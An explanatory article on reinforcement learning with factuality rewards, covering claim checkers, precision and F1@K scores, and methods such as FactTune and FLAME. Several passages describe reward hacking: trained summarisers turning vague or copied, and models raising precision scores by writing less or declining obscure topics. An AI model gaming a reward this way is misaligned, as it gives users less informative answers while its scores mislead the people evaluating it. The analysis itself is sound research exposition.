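# Reinforcement Learning with Factuality Rewards: FLAME, FactAlign and Related Methods

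## What is a factuality reward, and why is ordinary training not enough?

A factuality reward is a training signal that scores a language model's answers by whether their claims are true. A language model writes by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it can produce an invented court case as fluently as a real one. To compute the reward, an automatic system may compare an answer's claims with documents from a search engine, use another model to judge them, or measure how consistent the model's answers are when it is given the same question several times. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers began publishing such methods in 2023 to supplement training that mostly rewarded answers people liked.

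### Errors about the world and errors about a document

This problem is usually called hallucination. The field has no settled definition of the term, but here it means a fluent statement from a model that is false or unsupported by reliable evidence. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, adopt a common division into two types. Factuality hallucinations conflict with verifiable facts about the world, as when a biography gives the wrong birthplace, while faithfulness hallucinations conflict with a text the user supplied, as when a summary of a news article gives a figure that contradicts the article.

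A summary that repeats a newspaper's mistake is faithful to the article but false. If the model instead adds a minister's correct age from memory, the addition is true but unfaithful, because the article does not support it. In reward design the difference is mostly practical, since checking faithfulness requires only the source document, while checking factuality requires finding evidence first.

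### The stages of training a chat model

In pretraining, the model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Most of its factual knowledge comes from this stage, but it is not yet an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large pretrained Llama model that was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to continue. It produced George W. Bush, followed by fragments about gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Later stages train the model to give usable answers. The classic recipe, from OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, used roughly 10,000 example answers to imitate, human comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Laboratories now run many more rounds and add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics.

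Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers to questions, written by people or other models. The objective is still next-token prediction, which does not distinguish tokens that carry a fact from tokens that carry tone or layout. It also does not distinguish a birth date the model has already learned from one that is new to it.

A reward model is a second model that learns to predict which of two answers a judge would prefer. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $r$ is the single number it gives each answer as a score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

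Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model to earn more of that number. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of its starting version. The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the output probabilities have moved from the starting version, and a larger $\beta$ keeps them closer. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Far from that text, optimisation tends to produce answers that raise the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. A factuality score can either replace $r$ or be added to it.

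Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the older of the two main algorithms for this objective. It samples answers, scores them, and raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than expected. A value network, which is another copy of the model, provides this expectation by predicting the future reward at each token. PPO also clips its updates to limit the influence of any single batch.

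*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without the value network. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and the group average serves as the expectation. Answer $i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and all its tokens share it. Suppose that four answers have factual precision (the share of their claims that evidence supports) of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. Their advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Now suppose the scores are 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69. The advantages come out exactly the same, although a gap of 0.02 could easily be a mistake by the checker. Lambert describes this bias towards prompts with little variation in reward. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in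 *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, chose that variant for their factuality reward.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model and with sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the KL-constrained objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Rearranging that solution expresses the reward through the policy itself, as $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. Putting the result into the reward model's loss gives, for each pair,

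$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Minimising this loss raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, with larger updates when the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. The factuality score only determines which answer is used as $y_w$. The loss does not depend on the size of the gap between scores, so it treats a pair scored 0.9 and 0.5 the same way as a pair scored 0.71 and 0.70. In their DPO experiments, Chen and colleagues therefore kept only pairs whose precision differed by more than 0.1.

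Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which *KTO* (2024) introduced, does not need preference pairs. Each answer is labeled good or bad, and training pushes $\log (\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ above a baseline for good answers and below it for bad ones. Using the method for factuality requires choosing the factuality score at which an answer counts as good. *MR-Align* (2025), which applies KTO to factuality, describes it as robust to an imbalance between the two labels, which is useful when a strict checker labels most answers bad.

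DPO and KTO are normally offline, meaning that researchers collect and score the answers before training. PPO and GRPO are online, so they score the current model's answers during training. An offline method can use a checker that takes minutes per answer, but an online method runs the checker inside the training loop, where a slow one holds up training. The drawback of working offline is that the scored answers gradually stop resembling what the model now produces.

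### Why ordinary training can lower accuracy

None of these algorithms favours true statements on its own. They amplify whatever the examples contain and the judges prefer. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) traces a loss of accuracy to both the imitation stage and the preference stage.

In the preference stage, standard rewards often favour longer and more detailed answers, whether they derive from human or model preferences, and more detail creates more opportunities for error. For example, a judge who does not look anything up will probably find a biography with thirty claims, six of them wrong, more informative than one with ten claims, one of them wrong. A single score also has to cover helpfulness, tone and accuracy, and accuracy is the hardest of these to assess by reading. Rewards for solving problems do not obviously help either, since Chen and colleagues measured higher error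 rates in two reasoning models than in comparable models without that training.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and several others had already conjectured that SFT on example answers containing facts the model lacks would teach it to assert things it does not know. Consistent with this, Lin and colleagues found that a model became less accurate after imitating text that was more accurate than its own. Gekhman and colleagues ran the cleanest test of the conjecture.

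They first needed a working definition of what a model knows. They took PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model straight from pretraining, and a large set of short factual questions of the type "Where is Benedict located?". They put each question to the model with ten different sets of worked examples. Each time they recorded the model's most probable answer and sixteen random samples. If none of these 170 attempts was right, the question counted as Unknown, which was the case for roughly a third of them. The other questions fell into three grades:

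- **HighlyKnown:** the most probable answer was right every time.
- **MaybeKnown:** the most probable answer was right some of the time.
- **WeaklyKnown:** only random samples were ever right.

The team then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 question-answer pairs each, varying the share of Unknown pairs from 0% to 100%. The test questions shared no people, places or other entities with the training questions, so training could not supply the test answers. A drop in test accuracy meant that the model was making worse use of knowledge it already had.

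The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Early in training, after five to ten passes through the data, it had absorbed few of them, and removing them from the set made almost no difference to the test score. The damage came later. With a half-and-half mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after fifty passes. With only Unknown examples it fell from 37.5% to 25.8%, and on HighlyKnown test questions, which the model had answered almost perfectly, from 95.6% to 55.8%. Across all the mixtures a simple linear formula fitted well:

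$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples of each type that the model had learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. The formula explained 86% of the variation. Learning unfamiliar facts therefore hurt about as much as learning familiar ones helped. On question types absent from training, both effects were weaker but had the same signs (+3.2 and −3.0).

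Stopping early or filtering out the Unknown examples avoided most of the harm. Another remedy was to replace the answers in those examples with "I don't know". The model was then right on 61.8% of the questions it chose to answer, compared with 43.0% without the replacement, and its accuracy stayed at 61.8% through fifty passes. However, at the early stopping point it answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it got about 36% of all questions right, giving fewer correct answers as well as fewer wrong ones. Filtering too heavily can also lower accuracy. Training on HighlyKnown examples alone gave 40.5%, against 43.6% for MaybeKnown ones. These results cover one model and answers a few words long, and Gekhman and colleagues left longer texts to future work.

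Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the basic effect on other models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, whose accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on facts they had reliably known. Their results suggest a different explanation from Schulman's, in which new facts interfere with stored facts about similar-looking entities. They taught a model invented facts that each placed a location in a country, giving some locations city-like names, such as "Bergadena", and others random identifiers. The model learned both kinds completely. A million facts about city-like names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million facts about identifiers lowered it by between 0 and 4. If the main cause were a learned habit of asserting unknown things, the identifiers should have done similar damage.

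The same paper reduces this drop by adding a term to the SFT loss, closely resembling the KL penalty, that keeps the model's output probabilities near those of an earlier snapshot. The drop shrank from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned the new facts. On 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, the extra term cut the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7. Penalising changes to the model's internal weights was much less effective.

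This probably does not refute the older conjecture, because Kaplan and colleagues measured facts that the model used to know, and bluffing on questions it could never answer is a separate failure. There is evidence for that second failure in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, one of the studies reviewed in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). It found that fine-tuned models facing unfamiliar questions imitate the responses attached to unfamiliar training examples. Both mechanisms may well operate. Either one is a reason to prefer rewards on a model's own answers, because choosing among things the model already says introduces few new facts. For the same reason, such a reward can do little to teach a fact the model never had.

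### From summaries to open questions

The first step towards such rewards came in summarisation, where a summary can be checked against its source text. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, worked with XSum, a collection of BBC articles that uses each article's opening sentence as a summary of the rest. That sentence often contains details missing from the rest of the article. Earlier work had found that only about 20% of these summaries follow from their source, so a model that imitates them learns to add unsupported details.

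Roit and colleagues took a summariser that had already been through this ordinary imitation stage and trained it further with reinforcement learning. The reward for each finished summary was the log-probability that the article entailed it, as estimated by a classifier trained to judge whether one text implies another, combined with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. For the largest model, the share of summaries classified as entailed rose from 63.9% to 94.7%. This rise is weak evidence on its own, because the same classifier supplied both the reward and the measurement. However, human raters who read summaries of 100 test articles also found that 56.6% were fully supported by the source, up from 27.3%. By the same measure, 23.6% of the BBC's own summary sentences were fully supported.

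The training also had drawbacks that recur throughout this literature. The paper had warned that rewarding entailment alone encourages reward hacking through vague or copied text, and the summaries did become shorter (from about 22 words to about 18) and borrow more of the article's wording. Raters still judged them better at capturing the important points. A stronger KL penalty and less random sampling kept the summaries closer to their original length, but human-rated support then reached only 39.0%.

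An open question such as "Who was Marie Curie?" comes with no source document, and a long answer to it has no counterpart to the exact checks available for mathematics or code. Claim checkers offered a way round this. They split an answer into separate statements, look for evidence on each, and label it supported or unsupported. FActScore, a claim checker for biographies that appeared in 2023, made it possible to rank whole answers by factual precision, and training methods followed quickly:

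- **2023:** FactTune (DPO).
- **2024:** FLAME (DPO) and FactAlign (KTO).
- **2025:** the online methods KnowRL, TruthRL, Binary RAR and that of Chen and colleagues, which later work calls FactGRPO.
- **2026:** FAITH (PPO). In October Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, published the first independent reproduction of five of these methods (FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH), and none of the five reproduced in full.

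## How does a claim checker turn an answer into a score?

Most factuality rewards for long answers use one of three claim checkers. FActScore checks biographies against Wikipedia. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) searches the web, so it can cover other subjects. VeriScore (2024) also searches the web but skips statements that can't be checked, such as opinions. In all three, language models extract and judge the claims. People can do this too, but they are too expensive for training runs that score thousands of answers. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid about $4 per short biography in *FActScore*, and Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) paid about $7.50 per claim in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*.

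Suppose a model writes four sentences about Inger Holm, an invented botanist:

| Sentence | Supported claims | What a search turns up |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inger Holm was a Danish botanist, born in 1921. | 3 of 3 | Web pages confirm her nationality, profession and birth year. |
| 2. She studied in Copenhagen, joined the university's herbarium in 1950 and became its director in 1962. | 2 of 3 | She became director in 1968. |
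| 3. She described 40 species of moss and wrote a guide to the plants of Greenland. | 2 of 2 | Web pages confirm both. |
| 4. She won the Linnean Medal in 1975 and taught evening classes in Aarhus. | 0 of 2 | The list of medallists does not include her. She did teach the classes, but no web page mentions them. |

### Splitting the answer into claims

Labeling whole sentences true or false is too coarse. In ChatGPT's biographies, Min and colleagues counted an average of 4.4 facts per sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, as the second sentence about Holm does. FActScore therefore prompts a language model to break each sentence into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. The model processes one sentence at a time, so the fourth sentence would produce "She won the Linnean Medal in 1975", without Holm's name. The missing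 name isn't a problem because FActScore checks every fact against the person's Wikipedia article.

A web search for "She won the Linnean Medal in 1975" would be of little use, though, because the claim doesn't name the person. SAFE adds two prompts per claim. The first replaces vague references, turning "She" into "Inger Holm", and the second decides whether the claim is relevant enough to check. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found these steps slow, taking 35 minutes for 100 claims run through GPT-4 one after another. On five texts, the relevance check discarded 11% of 211 claims, and more than half of those were relevant, including a castle's construction dates in an answer to a question about castles.

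VeriScore extracts self-contained claims in a single step. Its prompt includes the user's question and a marked sentence, with up to three sentences before it and one after, and the model is to extract claims only from the marked sentence. Each claim must be verifiable, which Song and colleagues define as describing a single event or state, with any details of time and place needed to identify it. The extractor should return no claims for advice, opinions or fiction. It found 0.03 claims per sentence in GPT-4's short stories, compared with 2.31 in GPT-4's continuations of non-fiction books.

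Three raters compared VeriScore's claim lists with SAFE's (before the relevance check) on 120 texts, and preferred SAFE's in 26 of 360 judgements. One of their complaints was that SAFE splits sentences into too many claims. It split one sentence about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four claims, the first being "Longwood House is a place" and the last that it is one of the best such museums in the world. Every claim has the same weight in the score, so this sentence counts four times.

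Some statements lose part of their meaning when they are split into separate claims. Song and colleagues give the example that a 1968 championship win "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A checker can confirm the win and the reputation separately without establishing whether one led to the other. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting real-world claims improves verification when there is evidence for each part and the labels on the parts are reliable, but can make no difference or make verification worse when the evidence is coarse or the labels are noisy.

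*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 claims extracted by a language model and found that 409 matched the original answer and 397 could stand on their own. But when Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, fewer than half of the claim lists were identical. Some lists included bare song titles or counted "was a community leader" twice. One extra unsupported claim would lower the precision of Holm's biography by 0.06, from 7 supported claims out of 10 to 7 out of 11. Differences of that size can easily determine which of two answers a training algorithm treats as better.

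### Finding evidence and judging the claim

FActScore retrieves passages from Wikipedia, puts them in a prompt with the claim and the words "True or False?", and takes the answer to which the judging model assigns the higher probability. One version also tests how well another model can predict each word of the claim from a text collection, and accepts the claim only if it passes both tests.

VeriScore uses the claim as a Google query and gives the judge up to ten results, each with a title, a link and a short snippet. This works well for encyclopaedic statements but badly for claims that connect several things, such as the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. VeriScore's search returned no snippet that mentioned both the era and the stuffed tigers, so the claim counted as unsupported.

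One remedy is to read whole pages, as *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) does. Wan, Tan and colleagues report that it agrees more closely with human evaluation than the other checkers they tested. However, when Song and colleagues opened the full pages for 15 claims that the snippets had left undecided, they could settle only one. Longer evidence also makes judging harder. Niwa and colleagues tested six language models as judges, four small open ones plus GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, on claims from model answers to questions about misinformation in Japan. Given only the decisive passage, the six performed about equally well. Almost all did worse with a longer extract from the page, and the six then chose the right label out of three (supported, refuted, not enough information) for 65% to 75% of claims. When they had to pick the right source from up to ten pages, the open models mostly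 did worse still, while the two commercial models hardly did.

The same experiment gives a good reason to keep the rest of the answer out of the judge's prompt. Adding the question and full response made one open model, LLM-jp-4, label 93% of claims as supported instead of 54%, even though it was instructed to use them only to resolve references. The other open models showed a similar bias, apparently because they treated the answer as evidence for its own claims. The commercial models' labels changed little.

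### What "unsupported" covers

VeriScore initially used three labels. A claim was supported if the search results backed every part of it, contradicted if they conflicted with some part, and inconclusive otherwise. Human annotators labeled 320 claims and found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive. Because so few claims were contradicted, VeriScore merged the contradicted and inconclusive labels into "unsupported".

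By that count, only about 6% of unsupported claims conflicted with the evidence. The proportion varies with the material. It was about 31% in Niwa and colleagues' data, where professional annotators read candidate web pages (250 claims were refuted and 559 were left unsettled by the pages). Even there, most of the claims a two-label checker would reject had not been shown to be false.

The false claim that Holm won a medal and the true claim that she taught evening classes lower the reward equally. Deleting either one raises factual precision from 0.70 to 0.78. Over many answers, training will favour facts that are well documented online and worded much as they would be in an encyclopaedia. This most disadvantages people and places with little written about them.

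There is a decent case for counting inconclusive claims against an answer despite this drawback. If they were left out of the calculation, a model could invent details too obscure to check without lowering its score. The reward would also lose most of its ability to distinguish between answers, since 95% of the remaining claims would be supported on Song and colleagues' figures. Some later methods nevertheless check the whole answer against the retrieved documents and penalise only contradictions.

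### Precision, recall and F1@K

Let $T$ be the number of claims in an answer and $S$ the number of supported ones, also called the detail level. The usual scores are

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

with $F_1@K$ set to zero when $S = 0$. FActScore uses only the precision $P$, averaged over the prompts that the model does not decline. A model can therefore raise its score by writing less or by refusing to discuss obscure people, and Min and colleagues recommended publishing the refusal rate and the number of facts beside it. SAFE introduced $F_1@K$ to make very short answers less attractive.

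Holm's biography has $S = 7$ and $T = 10$, so its precision is 0.70. With $K = 20$, recall is $7/20 = 0.35$ and $F_1@20$ is about 0.47. Without the last sentence, $T$ falls to 8 and $S$ stays at 7, so precision rises to 0.875. Recall is still 0.35, and $F_1@20$ rises to 0.50.

They differ more over whether to add a doubtful claim. As long as $S$ is no greater than $K$, the formula simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{T + K}$$

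Adding a claim that has probability $p$ of being supported raises expected precision if $p > S/T$, which is 0.70 for Holm. It raises expected $F_1@K$ if $p > S/(T+K)$, which is 0.23 with $K = 20$. A model whose next claim has a 25% chance of being supported should therefore stop if the reward is precision and keep writing if it is $F_1@20$. With $K = 100$, the value *FactAlign* (2024) uses, the threshold falls to about 0.06, so the reward comes close to favoring every additional claim.

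This quantity is only loosely "recall", because it counts supported claims up to a quota, $K$, without comparing the answer with a list of what it ought to contain. $K$ is set by convention. Song and colleagues used the median number of claims that a pool of models produced in each domain, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations. Amatya and colleagues used 20 for biographies. They also showed that changing $K$ alone can change the score considerably. One set of biographies from an untrained model scored 0.44 with $K = 5$ and 0.33 with $K = 29$.

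A small change to the definition can reverse which answer scores higher. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) calculates recall from all verifiable claims, $T/K$, instead of only the supported ones. Under that formula, Holm's full biography scores 0.58 and the version without the last sentence scores 0.55, so a reward based on it would favour keeping two unsupported claims.

All of these scores give every claim equal weight. Min and colleagues listed this as an assumption. They also assumed that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three assumptions. Equal weighting is the hardest to defend outside biographies. Only a quarter of the claims in Niwa and colleagues' data answered the question directly, and all six judges were less accurate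 on those than on the supplementary ones. VeriScore also gives full credit to filler claims, which are true but do not address the question at all.

### How often checkers agree with people

Min and colleagues reported in 2023 that their automatic scores had an error rate below 2%. That figure describes the error in a model's average score, not in the verdicts on single claims. Human annotators, who agreed with each other on 88% to 96% of facts, found support for 58.3% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies, and the closest automatic version gave 58.7%. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out in such an average, but not reliably in a reward, which is computed for one answer at a time.

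The FActScore results also show that better verdicts can give a worse average. With ChatGPT as the judge, FActScore was more accurate on individual facts but scored ChatGPT's biographies too high, at 65.1%, because it mostly erred by accepting unsupported facts. The version that came within half a point for ChatGPT was 9.9 points too low for PerplexityAI, which writes from search results. Song and colleagues point out that SAFE's original validation used the same set of biographies, although its designers later applied it to 38 topics.

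The most informative check so far is a human audit by Amatya and colleagues from October 2026. They drew 300 claims from the answers of six models, 50 from each, with similar numbers that VeriScore had accepted and rejected. Two of the researchers labelled the claims independently, seeing the search results but not VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the claims they both labelled for support, so many of these judgements are hard for people too. On the 203 claims where their labels matched, VeriScore gave the same verdict 84% of the time.

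The annotators agreed with 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. If those rates hold for Holm's biography, about one of the three rejections is a mistake, and the share of claims that the evidence supports is about 0.78 rather than 0.70. The 84% agreement figure probably overstates the checker's accuracy, because it leaves out the claims on which the annotators disagreed with each other. Its agreement with the two annotators individually was 80% and 75%.

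For training, the kind of error a judge makes matters at least as much as the number of errors. A judge that wrongly accepts claims, as ChatGPT did in 2023, trains a model to keep making false claims, while one that wrongly rejects them, as VeriScore did in the audit, trains it to leave out true details. Wrong rejections seem safer in a reward, though they push the model further towards short, well-documented answers.

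The choice of evidence can affect the score more than the choice of judge. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biography claims twice with the same judge, first using web search and then using only the subject's Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about twenty points for every model that wrote full-length answers, with the untrained model going from 0.35 to 0.14. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported, and the ranking of the models changed. The answers were the same both times, so the missing support came mostly from what the article leaves out and what a keyword search fails to find in it.

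*FactAlign*, by contrast, had earlier found very little effect from replacing SAFE's Google search with a Wikipedia retriever, with correlations of 0.93 for the number of supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. The two results are compatible because correlation measures whether scores rise and fall together, so it can stay high even if every score drops. *FactAlign* also searched all of Wikipedia for questions on a range of topics, whereas Amatya and colleagues restricted each check to a single article, often on a fairly obscure person. Scores from checkers with different evidence are not directly comparable, and a reward based on a narrow source will penalize many true claims.

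### Making checkers faster and more accurate

Checking a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims with VeriScore takes 14 calls to the extraction model, 23 searches and 23 calls to the judge, which take about 100 seconds in total. Rajendhran and colleagues trained a single model with 8 billion parameters to do both the extraction and the judging. The answer's sentences serve as search queries, and the model reads all the resulting snippets at once (about 4,000 tokens) and writes a list of labeled claims. Its scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80 for individual answers and 0.94 for the averages of whole models. Agreement on individual claims is weaker. The model's list includes 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same label and about 18% with the opposite label, and it omits 15%. Because the model was trained on VeriScore's labels, it has presumably picked up some of VeriScore's tendency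 to reject true claims.

Other work aims to make checkers more accurate. *FactReasoner* (2025) judges claims together rather than in isolation. It builds a probabilistic model of which claims and documents support or contradict one another, then uses the whole network to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. It reports clear improvements over checkers that rely on prompts alone. However, researchers have been slow to leave the older design. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main measure.

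Rajendhran and colleagues sped up VeriScore but considered their version still too slow to be well suited to reinforcement learning. They cut the time spent running models from 83 seconds per answer to 9.5, but the time spent searching the web only from 21 seconds to 13.5, so searching now takes more than half of the total time. Chen and colleagues built their own faster version to use during reinforcement learning.

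## Can the model's own confidence replace outside evidence?

Searching for evidence is slow, and it penalises true details that no web page mentions. A model's own confidence could avoid both problems if it is higher for true claims than for false ones. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) tested this with FactTune, which trained the same models on outside evidence and on confidence. Confidence worked well on biographies and much less well on medical questions. Most later methods that improved on it used outside evidence again, but gathered it before training rather than during it.

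### FactTune's two rankings

In both variants of FactTune, a model first writes several answers to each prompt, ten for a biography and six for a medical question. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into claims, and the answer's score is the average of its claims' scores. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the higher-scoring one becomes the preferred answer for DPO. Pairs with equal scores are discarded.

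FactTune-FS takes its scores from FActScore and so relies on Wikipedia, as FLAME later did. FactTune-MC (for "model confidence") uses no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a specific question, so that "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" The looser question "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" would also allow "basketball", and a model that sometimes gave each answer would look unsure when it wasn't. Llama-1-7B then answers the question 20 times with random sampling, and a simple program groups the answers that use the same words. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group.

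Tian and colleagues trained on 296 people and 150 medical conditions and tested on 59 other people and 50 other conditions, using FActScore to count correct and incorrect claims per answer:

| Model | Training | Biographies: correct / incorrect | Share correct | Medical: correct / incorrect | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | SFT only | 13.8 / 12.2 | 56.8% | 10.8 / 6.3 | 63.0% |
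| Llama-1 | FactTune-FS | 14.8 / 3.8 | 81.2% | 10.9 / 4.5 | 70.7% |
| Llama-1 | FactTune-MC | 10.6 / 2.9 | 78.3% | 12.3 / 6.9 | 64.2% |
| Llama-2 | SFT only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Llama-2 | FactTune-FS | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
| Llama-2 | FactTune-MC | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |

On biographies, FactTune-MC, which uses the model's own confidence as the reward, achieved most of the improvement in precision that FactTune-FS did by checking claims against Wikipedia. But it also reduced the number of correct claims, while FactTune-FS increased it. On medical questions, FactTune-MC barely helped Llama-1 and gave Llama-2 less than half the improvement of FactTune-FS.

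The comparison somewhat favours FactTune-FS, because FActScore supplied both its reward and its test. But human raters confirmed a large improvement for FactTune-FS, from 58% to 85% correct on Llama-1's biographies. Tian and colleagues report no human ratings for FactTune-MC, although its test was independent of its reward. The Llama-2 models also learned from Llama-1's confidence rather than their own, because Llama-1 answered the questions in every experiment.

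### Consistent answers and consistent errors

A model's confidence helps predict whether its answer is true because of how models learn facts. If the training text stated someone's birth year many times, the model will usually give that year whenever it is asked, but if the text never mentioned it, the model has to guess, and its answers vary. Tian and colleagues rely on earlier findings that large models are well calibrated on short questions, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

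This breaks down when a model has learned something false, for example because a mistake is widespread in its training text. Suppose that FactTune-MC scores four of the claims about Inger Holm, the invented botanist:

| Claim | Twenty sampled answers | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1921 | 1921 (17 times), other years (3) | 0.85 | Yes |
| Became director in 1962 | 1962 (16), 1968 (4) | 0.80 | No |
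| Won the Linnean Medal in 1975 | 1975 (4), scattered other years (16) | 0.20 | No |
| Taught evening classes in Aarhus | Aarhus (9), Copenhagen (7), others (4) | 0.45 | Yes |

The average confidence is 0.575. Leaving out the invented medal raises it to 0.70, so training would discourage that claim. Leaving out the false date for the directorship lowers it to 0.50, so training would encourage the model to keep the error. Asking the model 2,000 times instead of 20 wouldn't help, since about 80% of the answers would still be 1962.

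Correcting the date to 1968 wouldn't raise the score either. The question would be the same and the largest group would still hold 16 answers, so the corrected biography would tie with the original. FactTune-MC measures how consistently the model answers a question, but doesn't check whether the claim matches the most common answer. A stricter version could count only the sampled answers that agree with the claim, but then 1962 would score 0.80 and 1968 would score 0.20, so DPO would train the model towards the wrong year.

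FactTune-MC measures confidence before training, using a model that the training doesn't alter. The risk is greater if the reward depends on how often the current model's answers agree with each other. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. If a model gave the correct year for Holm's directorship a fifth of the time and a particular wrong year more often, it would end up almost never giving the correct one.

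*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that training with rewards of this kind eventually collapses whatever the settings. Rewarding the probability of the whole text produced overly short answers, and rewarding low uncertainty per token produced repetition. Training details do affect how soon collapse happens. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), directly maximising certainty raised accuracy at first but then led to collapse. Intuitor, which uses certainty only to weight sampled answers against one another, stayed stable.

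### Asking the model to judge its own claims

Sampling 20 answers per claim means 300 extra answers for a biography with 15 claims. *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) instead shows the model a question and a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The probability of "true" is the claim's score. As in FactTune, the average score over all claims in a response determines which responses DPO trains the model to favor.

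The models were overconfident when used this way, so Zhang and colleagues trained a copy of each one to judge answers better, using about 50,000 prompts from Wikipedia and 32,500 multiple-choice questions. The copy learned to label sampled answers true or false according to whether they matched the known correct answer. Because this training relied on outside answers, the method avoids external knowledge only for the subjects it is tested on, although Zhang and colleagues present it as needing none.

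That extra training accounted for most of the improvement. On biographies, Llama-2-7B's factual precision rose from 40.5% to 42.7% with plain self-evaluation and to 46.5% with the trained judge. The biographies also became longer, so the number of incorrect claims in each rose from 12.7 to 14.4. Zhang and colleagues' run of FactTune-MC reached 42.7%, a much smaller gain than Tian and colleagues reported, possibly because it used far fewer training prompts.

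They also measured how often Llama-2-7B scored a correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. Plain self-evaluation reached 80% on common-sense questions but only 53% on medical exam questions and 51% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions. Training the judge raised these figures to 85%, 60% and 59%. The TruthfulQA result is what one would expect if models confidently repeat widespread errors. The medical result may also help explain why FactTune-MC improved medical answers so little, though that experiment used confidence scores from Llama-1.

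### Checking what the base model knows, once

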